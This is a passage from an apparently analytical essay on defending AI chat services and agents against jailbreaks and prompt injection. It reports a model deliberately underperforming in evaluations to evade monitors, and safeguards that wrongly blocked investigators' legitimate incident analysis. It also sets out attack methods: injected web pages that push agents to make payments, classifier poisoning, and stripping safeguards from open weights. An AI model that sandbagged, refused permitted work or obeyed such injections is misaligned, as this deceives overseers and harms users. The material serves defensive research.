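Some companies are making their agents ask users for approval less often. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most paid plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, the agent can take actions without asking each time. This avoids approval fatigue, but the remaining safeguards have to work without the user's help.

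### How much usefulness to give up

The strict designs keep an agent from doing many of the things people want it for, such as dealing with an inbox unsupervised. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this objection. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they suggest building agents for narrower purposes.

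Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because, in a real product, an unrestricted agent would keep stopping to ask for permission while a restricted one would work alone. When they counted only tasks completed without approval, the restricted agents did better. I find this convincing for companies that would otherwise require approval for every payment or email. It is much less convincing for customers who would let an unrestricted agent run without asking, and they are the most exposed to an attack.

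Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes organisations can reduce the risk of prompt injection but not remove it. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. David C advises developers to assume that a successful attacker has direct access to the model's tools. If an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after restricting those tools, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

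CaMeL is consistent with this view, because it can rule out certain actions but somebody still has to accept the risk of false summaries, badly written policies and careless approvals. For the mail assistant, a sensible compromise would be to apply strict limits by default and let the owner loosen them for a single task after seeing clearly what the assistant is about to do.

### Why this does little against jailbreaks

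All these designs treat the user as trusted. CaMeL treats only outside text as untrusted, so its privileged model follows the user's request. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the request goes straight to the model that makes the plan. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their threat model.

The policies also don't cover the chat service's answers, where its danger lies. Costa and colleagues check their policies before tool calls and treat a reply to the user as harmless, which is reasonable when the user owns the data. Labels don't help either, because any dangerous information the model learnt in training has no label.

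Some of the simpler patterns work against hostile users. A customer-service bot that can only choose from a list of approved links won't explain how to make a weapon, whatever the customer types. But students and nurses use the chat service because it can answer questions nobody anticipated. Least privilege can still limit the harm from a jailbreak. For example, if the company doesn't give the chat service a tool for designing DNA sequences, a customer who gets past its safeguards can't use one there.

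## Keeping a defence up to date

A rule that stops the mail assistant from writing to unknown addresses will work as well next year as it does today, however attackers word their e-mails. Classifiers and trained models become less effective sooner, because they learn from examples of attacks and attackers move on to new ones. The chat service depends almost entirely on classifiers and training, so its developer has to plan to update them regularly.

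### How fast a classifier ages

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak classifier performs over time without updates, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. They trained the classifier on the first month and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

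About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation, because AI companies don't publish their users' conversations. The researchers took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day they drew ten prompts at random, weighted half the time by total votes, to imitate novices who pick well-known prompts, and half the time by how fast votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They then gave each jailbreak its own harmful request. The other 900 came from forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

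Most of the drift in this collection is therefore a change in which of 76 prompts were popular, so the 5.5% is a poor guide to what would happen if attackers kept inventing new methods. A classifier would probably become outdated faster in that case.

### Letting the classifier label its own training data

Few companies could afford to have people label each week's traffic for retraining. Piet and colleagues tried a much cheaper method, in which people label only the first month of prompts. Every week after that, the current classifier labels all the new prompts. The system treats those labels as correct, adds them to the older data and trains a new classifier, which judges the following week's prompts.

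With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on correct labels did no better.

The method works as long as attacks change slowly. The current classifier still correctly labels a prompt that differs slightly from last month's, and the next classifier learns the difference from that example. If the first classifier is too weak, or attacks change too much between updates, wrong labels enter the training data. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

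| Data labelled by people at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Retraining on fewer prompts to save computation can also work less well than not retraining at all. When the researchers retrained only on the half of the prompts that the classifier was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.0% for a classifier they never retrained.

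A classifier that teaches itself has little chance against an attack unlike anything it has seen. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

1. It picks out conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the harmful request and the text around it, which may be a jailbreak.
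3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the same text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

The researchers tested both systems on strings from GCG, a gradient-search attack program that had produced none of the training data. Among the prompts that led to harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% and the self-taught classifier 14%. For AutoDAN, another attack program, the figures were 51% and 10%.

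On the 2023 collection, the monitor was the weaker of the two. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, because it makes too many mistakes to label training data unsupervised. Even that would be hard on a busy service, where a 1% false positive rate would give analysts more false alerts than they could read one by one.

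Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the classifier or don't try to get around it. Their results show that a developer can keep up as popular jailbreaks change, but not what happens when an attacker retests his prompt after each update and rewrites it if it no longer works.

### Injections on public web pages

There is less evidence on how real prompt injections change, but Google has started to collect some. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), they found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But the percentage alone doesn't show how many injections there were, since it could mean an increase from 100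 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000.

Prompt injection attacks are hard to count because most text that looks like an injection isn't an attack. Google found a lot of it in research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection. Some site owners tell AI assistants to tweet like a bird as a joke, and others ask them to recommend the owner's business. Others want to keep AI agents away, and a few of these direct the agent to a page that never finishes loading.

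The attacks that aimed to steal data or delete files were few and crude. @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), a Japanese account of the study, says most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated because agents are now more capable and attackers can use agents too.

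The scan mostly left out social media, and it couldn't cover private e-mail, where the attacks on our mail assistant would arrive. Other companies have found more serious attempts on the web. Help Net Security reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

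Zscaler, another security company, later found a website that posed as software documentation. It contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested an agent on 26 models, four made the payment, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attacker's account had received some money, but no payment matched the fee, so nobody knows whether the trick ever worked outside the test.

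Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee to a few dollars to stay below agents' spending limits. If so, attackers are already adapting to containment. A developer who limits each payment should also limit the total per day.

Most attacks on the open web are still simpler than the ones in research papers, which gives the mail assistant's developer some time. But a filter that does well against today's web pages may not do well against next year's. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection isn't a problem a company solves once and then stops working on.

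### The upkeep cycle

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out that people had broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed making constant repair the main strategy, which meant watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind after seeing only a few examples.

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues showed the defender one successful example of each of six known types of attack. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants of each type, using other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They used the variants, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a filter that reads the user's prompt.

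The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions. In one altered version, the filter was trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes and then tested on requests in Morse code. With these reductions, an attack that worked 48% of the time before the update would work less than 0.2% of the time in its original form and less than 3.2% in an altered one.

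Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to block. These patterns worked well on attacks of the same types but much less well on altered ones. The retrained filter improved substantially when it had more variants to learn from and when a more capable model wrote them. A more capable model didn't consistently help the other defences.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a version of this cycle since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cycle updates a small guard model that screens the traffic of Sangfor's customers.

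1. **Discover.** Staff collect new attacks from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. Software also looks for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and reports a group of similar ones once it contains at least 30. (Flags from account monitoring could supply samples too.)
2. **Confirm.** People decide whether the threat is real, describe it and gather at least 30 examples. This takes them about two hours.
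3. **Generate variants.** Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless, in about five hours. If the threat is a new disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, they disguise harmless requests in the same way. If it is a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, they write harmless questions on that subject.
4. **Select.** The system removes examples with wrong labels and runs the current guard model on the rest. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
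5. **Retrain.** The system trains a new guard from the original base model on everything it has kept from all rounds. This takes about six hours.
6. **Check for regressions and release.** A regression is a loss of performance on something that used to work. The system tests the new guard on the new threat and on all the earlier ones before it replaces the old guard.

The release rule uses the F1 score, which combines the guard's precision and recall:

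$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The new guard must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat must not fall by more than 5 points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new examples. If it fails in any other way, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which takes about eight hours. After a second failure, people take over.

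One round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. In two months, 15 new threats needed an update, and the system dealt with 14 of them. It failed on an attack in a language that has little training text and that the models generating the examples write badly. The guard's F1 score for misinformation about territorial disputes rose from 22 to 99. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that used the same disguises but weren't in its training data.

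Sangfor employees co-wrote the study, and the company's staff helped build the main tests. A threat counts as "closed" once the guard reaches the required score, even if some attacks still get through. If precision and recall are both 95%, the guard misses one attack in 20, so an attacker whose attempts are independent would have about an even chance of success within 14 tries. Ming and colleagues don't report what happened when attackers tried to get around the updated guard.

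### How many threats are open at once

Fifteen threats in two months is about one every four days. If we know how long each stays open, we can work out how many are open on average:

$$\text{open threats} = \text{new threats per day} \times \text{days until each is closed}.$$

At a rate of one new threat every four days, closing each threat in one day leaves $\tfrac14 \times 1 = 0.25$ open on average, and closing each in seven days leaves $\tfrac14 \times 7 = 1.75$. If threats arrive at random and independently, a developer who takes a day for each repair has at least one known hole in the defence 22% of the time, and a developer who takes a week has at least one 83% of the time.

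This calculation assumes that the team can work on several threats at once. According to Ming and colleagues, Sangfor's staff could handle at most three or four a month by hand. If seven or eight arrive each month, such a team's backlog grows by about four a month.

The count also leaves out threats the developer hasn't discovered. If attackers use each new method for ten days before the developer notices it, the average number of open threats is 2.75 with one-day repairs and 4.25 with seven-day repairs. Faster retraining still removes 1.5 threats, but 2.5 of the remaining 2.75 come from the delay in discovery. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours don't include this delay. A developer who can already retrain in a day would therefore gain more from noticing attacks sooner than from halving the training time.

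### Updating without retraining, and attacking first

Some systems require no training. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that keeps a library of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack methods from research papers, and typical harmful answers. Language models compare each new prompt and answer with this library. The guard searches the web for new material. It also adds a prompt to the library when its output check catches an attack that the input check missed.

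The input check started with an empty library and no outside material. It detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after about 90 attack prompts. Detection improved fastest when attackers reused a template. Attacks from programs that rewrite every prompt more freely, such as TAP, remained much harder to detect.

The feedback loop can learn only from attacks the output check catches. In a separate test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the output check caught 15.9% of those that got past the input check. The system is also slow, adding about seven seconds for the input check and nearly four for the output check. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts.

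Other developers look for new attacks instead of waiting for someone to use them. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attack program that collects strategies from public sources, combines and alters them, and keeps the ones that work. They train a guard on the attacks that succeed against its current version, as in the training described earlier for models.

Some families of attack were kept out of the training to test whether the guard got better at recognising unfamiliar ones. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the guard trained when the program had 50 strategies, and 26% against the guard trained when it had 200. When the program kept the same 50 strategies throughout, the success rate fell only to 49%. A growing collection of attacks therefore seems to help the guard against methods it hasn't seen, though about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still worked.

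OpenAI described a similar process in December 2025 for the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. This attacking model can try an injection in a simulation, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the text. One of its e-mails got the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. When the attacking model finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and adjusts the other safeguards. OpenAI can see the agent's reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. But it didn't publish how often attacks succeeded before and after each update, so outsiders can't judge how much the process helps.

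Searching in advance can find some attacks before anyone uses them, but it doesn't help against attacks that the search program would never generate. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people broke every combination that the program had failed to break. A developer therefore also needs to monitor real traffic.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty brings in outsiders to help find attacks. The developer publishes rules about what people may attack and what counts as a success, and pays anyone who privately reports a working attack. Anthropic paid up to $35,000 for attacks on its classifiers. A good report also saves work later in the cycle, because it explains how the attack works and includes examples the developer can use to generate variants.

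The rules of a bounty programme influence what people look for. If the chat service pays only for universal jailbreaks, someone with a method that works on three of its forbidden questions has no reason to report it. If it pays for every harmful answer, its staff will spend their time reading hundreds of versions of the same trick. The company has to exempt participants from the account limits, or its monitoring will block them. It should also tell them when they may publish, since anyone can use an attack that is published before it is fixed.

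A bounty has to continue after release, because each update creates a system that nobody has attacked yet. The payment also has to be attractive enough to persuade people to report an attack to the company, since a researcher may prefer the fame of publishing it and a criminal may offer more money for it.

A bounty that brings in no reports is weak evidence that the system is secure. Participants stop when they no longer expect to earn enough for their time, and the best attackers may never have taken part, as happened with Anthropic's earlier two-stage system.

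### How updates go wrong

An update can make a defence worse. The oldest known problem is forgetting, in which a neural network trained only on new examples can lose what it learnt from earlier ones as its weights change. A jailbreak that the defence used to block may then work again.

Sangfor avoids this by training each version from scratch on examples from every round. The score for attacks in classical Chinese stayed between 95 and 97 through five later updates. Training from scratch also makes a bad version easy to discard, because the next one doesn't build on it. But the training data keeps growing, so each update takes more computation.

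The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses can add up. The score on an old threat could fall by four points in each of five rounds, a total of 20 points, and every version would still pass. Developers can prevent this by also setting a minimum score that no later version may fall below.

Refusals can increase gradually in the same way. At its current pace, Sangfor would make about 90 updates a year. If each raised the false positive rate by 0.005 percentage points, the total increase would be 0.45 points. A service that receives a million harmless messages a day would then refuse 4,500 more of them. The developer could adjust the classifier's threshold after each update to keep refusals constant, as Peng and colleagues did with their filter, but the classifier may then miss more attacks.

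Good harmless examples, disguised in the same way as the attacks, help more, because a guard trained on disguises only in harmful requests learns to block the disguise itself. With such examples, the guard that Qi and colleagues trained let through 80% of a set of harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. It let through only 59% when they left the harmless training prompts undisguised, and 25% when they used no harmless prompts.

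Ming and colleagues found that training on easy examples helps too. After training only on examples that the old guard got wrong or was unsure about, the new guard flagged 8.8% of harmless prompts about gambling. Adding some easy examples reduced this to 1.5% and helped the guard catch more of the harmful prompts.

Attackers can also deliberately feed the system misleading training data, which is called poisoning. A classifier retrained each week on its own labels is an obvious target. An attacker could send thousands of prompts that are just harmless enough to pass, then move them slightly closer to a real jailbreak each week. Each accepted prompt would be used to train the next classifier as an example of harmless text. Piet and colleagues saw no sign of poisoning, but they assumed that nobody would attempt it.

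An attacker can also make the system block ordinary users. GuardrailAgent chooses public collections of jailbreaks partly by their popularity and adds them without human review. Someone could label ordinary nursing questions as jailbreaks, publish them in a collection, and promote it until the system adds it.

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, show that poisoned data can also harm future updates. In one attack, a network learning to recognise digits in stages is trained on pictures of a 2 labelled 9 before it has seen a real 9, and it then has trouble learning what a 9 looks like. They tested this kind of attack on two small collections of images, not on filters for language models, so we don't know how well it would work on those filters. The attacker needs control over some of the training data and some knowledge of what the network will learn next.

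Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each round, partly to make poisoning harder. This takes two hours per threat, which seems like little time for the protection it gives. A developer can also keep a set of human-labelled examples out of training. If a new version suddenly does worse on them, the developer can return to the old version and look for the cause.

This protected set will also become outdated. Once a developer has trained on an attack and its variants, a good score on similar examples mostly shows that the training worked. Public benchmarks don't grow when new attacks appear, so a guard can keep a high score while its protection against current attacks gets worse. The old tests are still useful for detecting regressions, but the developer needs new attacks made against the latest version to find out whether the defence is still strong.

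These repairs work only if the developer controls the running system. A company can update its own chat service for every customer at once, but it can't recall model weights it has published. Anyone with a copy can keep using the version with the known weakness, or remove the filters around it. Software that customers install themselves poses a similar but smaller problem, because some forget to update it. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore ask whether the model would be safe enough if nobody ever repaired it.

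### Attackers who adapt to the updates

The main open question is whether a developer can update faster than an attacker can respond to the updates. Suppose an attacker needs $T_a$ days to find a working method, and the developer then needs $T_d$ days to notice it and close it. If the attacker starts looking again as soon as the method stops working, the share of time he has a working attack is

$$\frac{T_d}{T_a + T_d}.$$

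AISI's expert needed about seven hours, or one working day, to find a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model. If an attacker needs a day to find each new jailbreak and the developer takes a day to notice and close it, the attacker has a working jailbreak half the time. If the developer takes a week to notice and a day to repair, that rises to 89% of the time. To reduce it to 10% with a total delay of one day, the developer would have to make each new search take nine days. An attacker who keeps searching while the current jailbreak still works, and saves new ones for later, will have a working jailbreak more often than these figures suggest.

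Quick repairs are therefore not enough unless they also make the next attack harder to find. The results of Qi and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because their guard improved against families of attack it hadn't seen. But newer attackers did well against older guards. The attack program with 150 strategies got past the guard from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time, so a guard soon becomes less effective if its developer stops updating it. Neither result measures how much longer an attacker needs to get past the guard after each update.

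Peng and colleagues tested altered attacks, but they chose the alterations in advance instead of letting an attacker respond to the new filter. Sangfor's guard faces real attackers, some of whom may be adapting, but the study doesn't measure this. A better test would run for several months, with the developer releasing updates at the normal pace and paid attackers trying to break each new version. The testers would record how long each successful attack took to find and how long it kept working. If new attacks took longer and longer to find, that would show the updates were working.

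Even effective updates may come too late for the chat service. The customer in its threat statement can prepare all his questions in advance, and once he has a universal jailbreak, he needs only a few hours to ask them. Blocking the jailbreak the next day stops other people from using it, but he keeps the answers he already has. A fast fix helps more with the mail assistant, because it protects every owner whose assistant is updated before it reads the attacker's message.

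## Judging the whole system before and after release

The chat service's developer has to decide whether to release it by considering red-teaming hours, false positive rates, rules for closing accounts and a repair schedule together. These can't all be measured on the same scale.

### Five steps for a developer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which came out in February 2025, recommends five steps:

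1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. They can stop someone who has access from getting harmful output, keep attackers from getting access at all, or keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-teaming and static tests, and have third parties either collect this evidence or check it.
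4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make a sufficient safeguard insufficient.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the release, and show the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it.

The final decision, whether the whole system is safe enough, is the hardest. An expert may need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, but whether that delay protects the public depends on how many people would try and what they could do with the answers they got.

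### From attacker effort to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through this decision for an imaginary developer. The developer has to defend the claim that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold. (If the model is too weak to help an attacker, the developer can argue that instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case.)

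The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would make. Red-teamers try to get the protected model to answer these requests, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after a given number of hours. An answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.

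Constant account bans would disrupt this test, so the system only notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the attacker, earn large sums for success and own no shares in the company. The developer fixes the vulnerabilities they find every 24 hours, as it would after release, and also after every three requests they fulfil. It must not otherwise train on their prompts, or the safeguards could overfit to those testers.

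An "uplift model" then converts the hours into harm. The yearly risk in a situation $A$ is

$$R(A) = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the harm from one success, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and $p_A(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

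Safeguards enter the model as lost time. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per day and needs $E(r)$ days to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose an attacker needs 40 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success. If the safeguards add 30 days, the attacker needs 70 days to reach the same chance, and many attackers will have given up by then.

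After release, the imaginary developer keeps the red team working and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a real attacker might. If the risk model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so the one-month deadline was short enough.

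They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

### A short case for the chat service

This simplified version for the chat service uses invented numbers. Ten people a year attempt to make a weapon, and each gives up after 13 weeks. The developer accepts at most 0.02 extra successes per year, or one every 50 years.

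Finding a way past the classifiers takes the attacker 30 hours, or about a week of work, and triggers 150 flags. The service closes an account after ten flags, so he needs 15 accounts. If identity checks mean that each account takes two working days to get, the accounts add another six weeks.

| Situation | Weeks lost | Weeks left | Chance of success | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
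| No chat service | | 13 | 0.1% | |
| No safeguards | 0 | 13 | 1.0% | 0.09 |
| Classifiers only | 1 | 12 | 0.9% | 0.08 |
| Classifiers and account closures | 7 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| Published universal jailbreak | 0 | 13 | 1.0% | 0.09 |

The service passes only because of the account closures, which depend on the classifiers' flags. A real developer would replace the 30 hours with its own red-teaming results.

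The weakest assumption is that the developer can respond in time once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more, and experts in their example put that number at three. But the chat service's attacker can ask all his prepared questions in one afternoon.

With ten attempts a year, each lasting three months, an average of 2.5 are under way at any time. If all those attackers used the jailbreak on the day it appeared, their chance of success could rise from 0.2% to as much as 1%. That could add as much as 0.02 expected successes to the 0.01 in the table, putting the service over its threshold even if the developer repaired the classifier that evening.

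This is an upper limit because some attackers wouldn't hear of the jailbreak in time, and those whose experiments went wrong couldn't ask follow-up questions after the developer fixed it. The developer could also cap how many detailed biology answers an account gets per day, though students would run into the cap when studying for exams.

The safety case's assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use has also become weaker since 2025. Clymer and colleagues argued that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so this isn't evidence that it would cheat without such pressure.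 But a developer of a model this capable now needs a better argument that the model will behave the same way in use as in tests.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The safeguards in that case try to keep an attacker from reaching knowledge the model already has. A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering the training text of several 6.9-billion-parameter models.

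A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier could then review the rest and put harmless documents back. The strictest version skipped this review and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the main training data. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

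O'Brien and colleagues tested whether someone with the weights could restore the knowledge missing from their filtered models. They trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training within several hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

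But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful subjects, helped prevent this. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put the information in the prompt.

The attack's ten thousand steps were also cheap to run. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, they took about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which one modern data-centre chip can perform in less than a day. The test shows a large improvement over other safeguards, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker with $20,000 could succeed by training for longer. Finding suitable text might be harder for the attacker than paying for the compute.

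In a later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at others. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost only about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

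The chat service doesn't publish its weights, so its customers can't retrain the model. Filtering the training data would leave less for a jailbreak to extract, but a customer with a biology degree can paste research papers into the prompt or have a search tool find them. A narrow filter may also leave a capable model with enough general biology to work out what is missing, while a broad one would make the service useless to students. The small models in *Deep Ignorance* provide little evidence on this, because the researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly.

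### Different access for different customers

A company can avoid part of this trade-off by giving different customers different capabilities. In April 2026, OpenAI began offering a cybersecurity model to "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*). It went further with GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. The wider release came with stricter safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitors around the model still have to handle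 the other 8.5%.

In the uplift model, restricting access lowers the number of attackers who can use the capability at all, so it still helps when somebody publishes a jailbreak for the public version. It works less well if an attacker steals a tester's account or works for an approved organisation. The company may also want to admit more customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

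Restrictions can also shut out people who need the capability. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's investigators tried to use advanced closed models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards wrongly classified this as an attempted attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

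Those open-weight models limit how long a restriction can help. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, withholding a cyber capability gives defenders about half a year to prepare. AISI is also testing whether coding agents can rebuild partly disclosed biological AI tools. Its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that such rebuilding could undermine restrictions on access.

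Safeguards outside the AI industry help even when the model has none. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that an attacker with good information still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. RAND recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early and preparing to respond to an attack. If screening halved each probability of success in the chat service's table, a published jailbreak would cause 0.045 extra successes a year instead of 0.09. Better classifiers wouldn't change that figure, because the jailbreak already gets past them.

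### Where the effort should go

Money spent on one safeguard isn't available for another, and people disagree about which should come first.

Supporters of robust models and classifiers can point out that a public chat service has few alternatives, because the harm is in the answer. AISI's experts also took far longer to find a universal jailbreak in the newer of two models, so the investment seems to help. This argument is strongest for jailbreaks of a hosted service when attackers have to find the method themselves.

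Other security engineers prefer to assume that the model has already failed. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance that Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes. They recommend denying tool calls by default. If an employee can't open a record in the normal application, an agent working for that employee shouldn't be able to open it either. Designs like CaMeL apply this approach in detail. It is the best defence against prompt injections that try to trigger an action, but it does almost nothing to prevent a dangerous answer in a chat window.

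The argument for withholding a capability is that no prompt can extract what a system doesn't have. For published weights, this may be the only safeguard that survives, since users can remove refusal training and filters. RAND's researchers found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. Withholding also makes sense for a hosted model when even one successful attack would be intolerable, because every classifier misses some attacks. But legitimate users lose the capability too, and attackers may be able to supply the missing knowledge or get it elsewhere.

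Specifying the attack resolves much of the disagreement. I would spend the mail assistant's budget first on tool limits and then on training against false summaries, which tool limits can't prevent. The choice is harder for the chat service. In the example, account closures delayed the attacker by six weeks and classifiers by only one, so stricter identity checks look like the better next investment. But after somebody publishes a jailbreak, neither defense helps much, and the developer would need to withhold something or rely on safeguards outside the service.

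### Who checks the case

Developers mostly judge the safety of their own systems. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on dangerous capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI used its own framework to decide that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

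Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's next flagship model with different safeguards switched off. With its biological classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests for help in getting past the screening of DNA orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all these requests even without the classifiers.

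SecureBio first got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. That was enough time to fix missing refusals, but it would have been very little time to redesign a safeguard.

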